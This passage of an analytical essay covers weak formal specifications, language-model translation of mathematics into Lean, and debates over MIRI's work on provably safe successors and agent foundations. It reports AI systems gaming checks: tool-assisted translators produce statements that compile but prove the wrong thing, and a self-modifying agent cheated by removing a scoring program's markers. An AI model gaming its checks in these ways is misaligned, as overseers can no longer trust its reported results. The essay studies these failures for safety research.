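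*SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of plausible wrong outputs it rejects. One example specification, for finding the largest number in a list, requires only that the answer not be negative, and only when the list has more than one number. This specification would accept 5 as the answer for the list 3, 8, and would accept any answer for a list with one number.

Fonseca and colleagues made random changes to IronFleet until they found an altered program that ignored the once-only rule and still passed verification. This took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts for the three functions they changed. They knew which functions to change, so a blind search would have taken longer. They also tested the specification alone, by combining it with the specification of a simple counter. They proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value, which showed that the specification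 lacked the once-only rule.

### Vacuous truth

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the engineers want a rule for abnormal sensor readings (below 10 or above 90) but type "and" instead of "or". No reading is both below 10 and above 90, so every controller satisfies the rule, including one that poisons the town.

Engineers can guard against this by finding at least one realistic case to which the rule applies. They can also run the verifier on a false statement under the same assumptions. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the tool is broken. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running such tests regularly, and theirs exposed a fault in IronFleet's build tool.

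### Machine-written mathematics

Language models now write many formal statements, so researchers can measure how often a formal statement differs from the intended one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean compiles any well-formed statement, regardless of its meaning. The researchers therefore accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models both rated it faithful. On a random sample of 59 translations from another system, this method agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

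The most successful of the eight systems was an agent that could use several tools, including Lean's error messages. It produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. One of the source statements was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In Lean's mathematical library, the "inverse" of any matrix that doesn't have one is the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions, even though it doesn't contain the identity.

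Error messages from Lean helped the agent a lot, but also increased this kind of failure. Without tools, the same language model produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. Dalrymple has argued that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. That is true when the statement is fixed, but a system that also writes the statement can satisfy the checker by changing what it has to prove.

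Some errors in translating a theorem into formal language are caught when somebody tries to prove the result. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. If the translation omits the condition that the set is nonempty, the statement is false, and Lean will not accept a proof of it. Swapping the order of "there is" and "for every" is more dangerous. The theorem requires a single point $x$ where the function is at least as large as at every other point $y$. The swapped version requires only that for each $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. This is trivially true, since $x$ can be $y$, so somebody could prove it and then cite it as the real theorem.

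Newer models seem to make far fewer of these errors. When Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, over 94% of each model's translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, the only judge for this test, accepted 83%. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. The tested models' overall error rate is unknown because one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, nobody rechecked the accepted translations, and both tested models may have seen the textbooks in training.

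Better translators also make an imperfect judge less useful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and catches 90% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8% are correct. People who check the rejections by hand would spend most of their time on good translations.

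### Two translations of the same text

Comparing independent translations avoids the need for a known correct answer. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, applied this method to the numerical conditions for joining clinical trials, such as age limits. One language model translated the text into a Dafny specification, another independently wrote a program from the same text, and the verifier checked whether the program matched the specification.

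In a first version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This was nearly worthless as evidence because the shared list prevented the models from interpreting the text differently. When two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each read the original text, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate and directly contradicted each other on 26.4%. A newer pair, GPT-5.6 luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed on 34.4%. In one case with a weaker model, the program passed only because it called the other model's specification instead of using its own reading.

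These figures probably overstate how often models misread the text. Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied, so some disagreement was by design. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct either, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues note about their own judges.

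Sometimes the original text is ambiguous. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate category for translations that can't be judged faithful or unfaithful because the source leaves a real choice open and reasonable readings give different verdicts. For example, if the town's rule is that chlorine must average no more than 4 milligrams per litre, one engineer may formalise it as an hourly average and another as a yearly one. Both readings fit the rule, so the town has to decide which it wants.

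## Whether research on provable successors bears on practical safety

Researchers have argued since 2013 about whether proving things about successors is the right aim. They disagree about whether solving the successor problem would make real systems safer, and about whether anyone can tell without experiments that a formal concept is the right one.

### A clean concept of the wrong thing

A participant in an online discussion of True Names doubted that useful ones exist in general. For example, the participant accepted tiling as a True Name for building successors, but objected that people care about how successors behave and that "we don't care" whether an agent can prove theorems about the ones it builds. A correct theory can also be of little help. The Standard Model of particle physics describes all the physics that matters in protein folding, but scientists still had to invent the AI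 system AlphaFold.

Another participant replied that, in the history of science, almost every concept looks messy before somebody finds the theory behind it. Newton's early notes on optics, for example, are mostly lists of facts, and only hindsight shows which ones were relevant. The participant expected people who study agents for long enough to find similar regularities, but admitted that this intuition was hard to put into words.

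The reply is a reason to keep looking for concepts, but it doesn't defend tiling. The objection to tiling is that it is a precise concept of something other than safety, not that it is messy.

### Choosing successors that are easy to check

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, raised this kind of complaint in a 2013 discussion with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem. Programmers also prove facts about programs all the time, even though no algorithm can do so for every program, because they choose programs they can analyse. A self-modifying system could likewise choose successors that are easy to reason about.

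Steinhardt sketched a method that sorts the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draws an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first might lead to some state in the second. For the chlorine controller, the groups could be "too little", "acceptable" and "too much". If no arrow leads out of "acceptable" under a proposed new program, that program keeps acceptable water acceptable, and with three groups this is trivial to check. He also suggested requiring a proof that each change is safe. This would exclude some safe changes that have no proof, but he didn't think that was much of a restriction.

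Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the Löbian obstacle at MIRI, answered that the obstacle has nothing to do with safe changes that lack proofs. MIRI's work starts by requiring a proof for every change. The obstacle arises with the millionth successor, which a much cleverer predecessor will design on principles that today's designers don't understand. Neither the designers nor the first system can analyse that successor's code in advance, so both have to argue that safe systems build only safe systems, and Löb's theorem prevents the first system from making that argument.

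Both seem right about different designs. A fixed gate like Amin's avoids the obstacle, but Fallenstein's difficulty returns if the system is allowed to replace the gate. In another participant's example, a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. If the AI may also rewrite its own code, including the module, the module would presumably let it replace a slow sorting procedure with a faster one, since somebody can prove that the two always produce the same list. It is much harder for the module to approve a cleverer replacement for itself that will allow actions the old module can't assess, because it would have to rely on the new module's assessment of those actions.

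Another proposal is to run each candidate successor in simulation instead of using logic. This is a sensible way to test a program, but it covers only the situations the simulation includes.

### The emulated brain

Fallenstein then offered a test case to find out where the two of them disagreed. In it, a computer emulates Steinhardt's whole brain, and the emulation tries to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values. It considers billions of mostly small changes to itself and judges each one by careful, ordinary human reasoning. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. Either the emulation would end up with very different values or stop working, or it would realise how much confidence each change requires, find that ordinary reasoning can't provide it, and never make most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence.

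A rough calculation shows the force of this. If each change has an independent probability $p$ of permanently corrupting the emulation's values, the chance that they survive $n$ changes is $(1-p)^n$. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes,

$$(1-p)^{10^9} \ge 0.99 \quad\text{requires}\quad p \le 10^{-11}, \text{ approximately}.$$

Nobody reasons about their own mind with an error rate of one in a hundred billion.

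But the calculation assumes that every error is permanent. An emulation that kept backups, and let an unmodified copy inspect the results and restore the old version, could tolerate far more errors. Proofs also achieve such a low error rate only if the definition of "my values" is correct. If it isn't, the same mistake affects all billion changes, so the errors are no longer independent. Fallenstein makes a good case that repeated self-modification needs very high reliability, but a weaker one that proofs would provide it.

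Steinhardt accepted, with some hedges, Fallenstein's guess about why they disagreed. Steinhardt thought the existence of human reasoning made it likely that some safe way of reasoning is closer to human reasoning than to formal logic. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. Steinhardt's deeper objection was to the method, because the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and he had seen no concrete example in which the obstacle caused trouble. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, since nobody knew how to write down a realistic general AI of any kind.

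Paul Christiano, who had worked on the probabilistic approach with MIRI, took a position between them. He agreed that the discussion had overstated the importance of his result, but he thought there was something real to explain, because no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", even though people seem able to reason this way.

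A more hostile participant took the experts' lack of interest as evidence that MIRI was mistaken. MIRI's side answered that it had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference. It also said it didn't expect much interest, because strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. A computer systems specialist suggested waiting a decade or two before judging, since formal verification had taken decades to become a normal part of computer science.

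### What the funder's reviewers concluded

The most thorough outside assessment came three years later, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to settle. Only one concerned systems that reason about computations like their own, so the review barely covered the successor problem and did not include the 2013 work on tiling.

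Outside academics and two of four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four results. The advisers included Steinhardt and Christiano, who had already argued about the subject. The fifth result, on logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up yet. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety.

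Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The paper on self-referential reasoning did best technically, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000 but declined to give \$1.5 million a year for two years.

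MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that is true, the poor marks for progress are weak evidence of a lack of progress, but outsiders also have no obvious way to check MIRI's opinion of its own work. The judgement about deep learning is more useful because it is about relevance and is conditional. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so the case in which the advisers expected least from the agenda now looks likely.

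The following year, MIRI received a grant of \$3.75 million over three years, or \$1.25 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). That was close to the annual sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, which includes the successor problem, logical uncertainty and decision theory. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Dewey doubted that the research would apply to the advanced systems people eventually build. He saw more promise in training AI systems to learn from people how to reason, since such a system might judge changes to itself about as well as a careful person could, without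 anyone formalising how. He still thought the work deserved some support and didn't regard his assessment as final.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued for supporting MIRI's research on the grounds that it helped cover the possibilities, since no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. This justifies spending some money on the research whether or not the assumptions are true, so it isn't evidence for them.

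### Removing confusion

MIRI's main answer to "we don't care" is that the formal problem is meant to expose what researchers don't understand about how one system can trust another, whether or not anyone builds an agent that proves theorems about its successors. Reducing that confusion could help developers better predict, avoid and fix safety problems, even without exact equations for what an AI system does. Some advocates also hope for a precise theory that developers could use to build an agent they understand, which would require such equations.

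MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) credits Jessica Taylor with writing up the motivations. Taylor distinguishes a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from the reasoning it produces, which by default they don't. The designers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo understood its search procedure and training method, but not how its trained networks evaluated a position. If designers have no good account of how to trust a successor, a powerful system that has to make such judgements will presumably make them using reasoning that nobody understands.

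There is some evidence that the formal work removes confusion. Löb's theorem shows what is wrong with the plausible argument that an agent that acts only on proofs can trust a successor that does the same. The procrastination paradox exposed a flaw in an attractive fix, and Demski's move from proofs to expected utility is consistent with the claim that the problem leads people to better questions. But most of the confusion removed so far concerned agents that act only on proofs, and hardly anyone is trying to build those. Advocates would have a much stronger case if they could name a mistake that the developers of a real system avoided because of this research.

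### Working without experiments

The dispute about experiments extends beyond the successor problem to all of agent foundations, the attempt to understand agents mathematically. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes doing this research by reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He says being asked about experiments feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He writes that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, that creating one to study would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents and only need to understand it.

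His model is the theory of computation. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have worked out what computation is without knowing about transistors. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues more bluntly that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and probably nobody can do so meaningfully afterwards, so safety research needs theories that go beyond what anyone can currently test.

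A long anonymous comment under Altair's post makes the case against. It argues that for every mathematical model that describes a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and only testing them against the facts can tell them apart. People remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The theory of computation may be a lucky exception, because many other intuitive ideas have resisted formalisation. The commenter also rejected the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, since humans are intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and current AI models are cheap to test. The commenter doubted that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either would apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be just as messy.

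One respondent listed concepts that began with thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be irregular crystals. The respondent added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the few successes of abstract thought account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that scientists then checked and corrected those theories against observations.

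Altair said that the critic had read too much into the post. He hadn't meant "experiments" to cover every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he doesn't have one yet, so there isn't much to check. This position is more defensible than the one in *Agent foundations*. If the finished theory should predict the behaviour of current systems, then those systems must show enough of the phenomenon to test the theory, even if they don't help in inventing it.

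The example of Turing doesn't clearly favour either side. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Two readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper was an attempt to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair accepted that he wasn't sure of the history. The correction supports the argument that abstract work can prove useful unexpectedly. On the other hand, Turing analysed a person calculating with pencil and paper, which he could observe many people doing, whereas nobody has yet observed an agent that is far more capable than people and rewrites itself.

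A third reader, Mateusz Bagiński, thought it an open question whether a theory of agents will look like the theory of computation or like the study of complex systems. In the study of complex systems, a surprising measurement often comes before the theory that explains it. For example, biologists had noticed a regular relation between animals' size and their metabolism (Kleiber's law) before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from how bodies distribute resources.

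Cole Wyeth offered the thread's only concrete prediction from theory. He had expected language models, without extra training, to do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from a universal prior like AIXI's, and apparently they do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and the result concerns prediction, so it doesn't bear directly on whether an agent can trust its successor.

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) proposes a middle course in which researchers deliberately create small, contained examples of deception and similar problems in current models, measure them, and build a general theory from the results. It argues that theory has historically needed a huge base of evidence and constant exchange with practice.

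### Whether a middle course makes sense

A post from June 2026 argues that this kind of compromise is meaningless because agent foundations is either a well-defined subject or an ill-defined one. If it is well-defined, like computability, it has its own network of concepts and proofs and needs no grounding in experiments, just as building computers didn't add anything to computability theory. If it is ill-defined, it is like an attempt around 1800 to find one explanation for the blue of lapis lazuli, the blue of the sky and blue as a symbol of death in German poetry. Experiments should then go towards whatever is left once the confusion is resolved.

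The dilemma may be sound for a finished field, but researchers have to choose what to work on before they know which kind of subject they have, and experiments can help them find out. The post partly concedes this by allowing that experiments can identify which parts of a theory are worth pursuing, though it holds that this happens outside the theory itself. A commenter pointed out that a theory can be valid without experiments but has to describe the actual problem to help solve it. Tiling, for example, is well-defined and has its own theorems, but its relevance to safety is still in doubt.

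*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, also from June 2026, complains that researchers who give up on the field never prove that its goal is impossible. Immanuel Kant tried to list every possible definition of God and show that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. The post suggests doing the same for agency, one level of abstraction at a time. Computation, for example, can be defined in terms of what an ideal machine can compute, how many steps that takes, the physics of our universe, or a particular chip. The attempt would either refute the field or reveal unexplored directions.

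The post is, by its own description, incoherent and in the middle of a major revision, and it has refuted nothing so far. But its question is worth asking about the successor criterion. That criterion has enough content for Löb's theorem to apply, but it allows any goal $G$, so nobody could derive from it alone that a town's water is safe.

### What would count as evidence

Several participants have said what would change their minds. Fallenstein asked for a convincing case that an emulated person could safely make many changes to itself by ordinary reasoning. Steinhardt wanted a concrete example of the obstacle causing trouble. The anonymous critic wants predictions about people or current AI models, and Altair expects to offer some once he has a theory.

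Self-modifying programs barely existed in 2013, but they exist now. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) writes that AI systems are starting to build themselves, though he doubts that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence. MIRI estimated that strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away, which meant 2028 at the earliest. Whether that estimate has already proved wrong depends on what "strongly" means. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around a language model but leaves the model unchanged.

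That system improves without proving anything about its successors, so the obstacle never arises. This slightly supports Steinhardt's view, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also didn't expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building such systems. The agent that cheated by removing the scoring program's markers doesn't support Fallenstein's view either, because a check that required proof of a higher score would have allowed the same change.

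A long run without failures wouldn't resolve Fallenstein's worry. Suppose a system changed itself 80 times, as many rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine ran, and careful inspection found that none of the changes had corrupted its goal. If the changes were independent, we could be 95% confident that the chance of corruption per change was below about 3.7%. The billion-change case requires a chance of one in a hundred billion. No experiment of practical size could show that ordinary testing is reliable enough for that case.

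Experiments could more easily show that errors accumulate. Researchers could let a program modify itself for many generations, use ordinary tests to decide which changes to accept, and keep a separate measure of what the designers wanted that the program cannot access. If the hidden measure fell while the test scores did not, ordinary testing would have failed in the way Fallenstein predicted. Running the same program again, but requiring a proof for each change, would then show whether proofs prevent the decline or preserve the same mistake. The experiment could also let operators restore old versions, since the case for near-perfect reliability depends heavily on errors being permanent.
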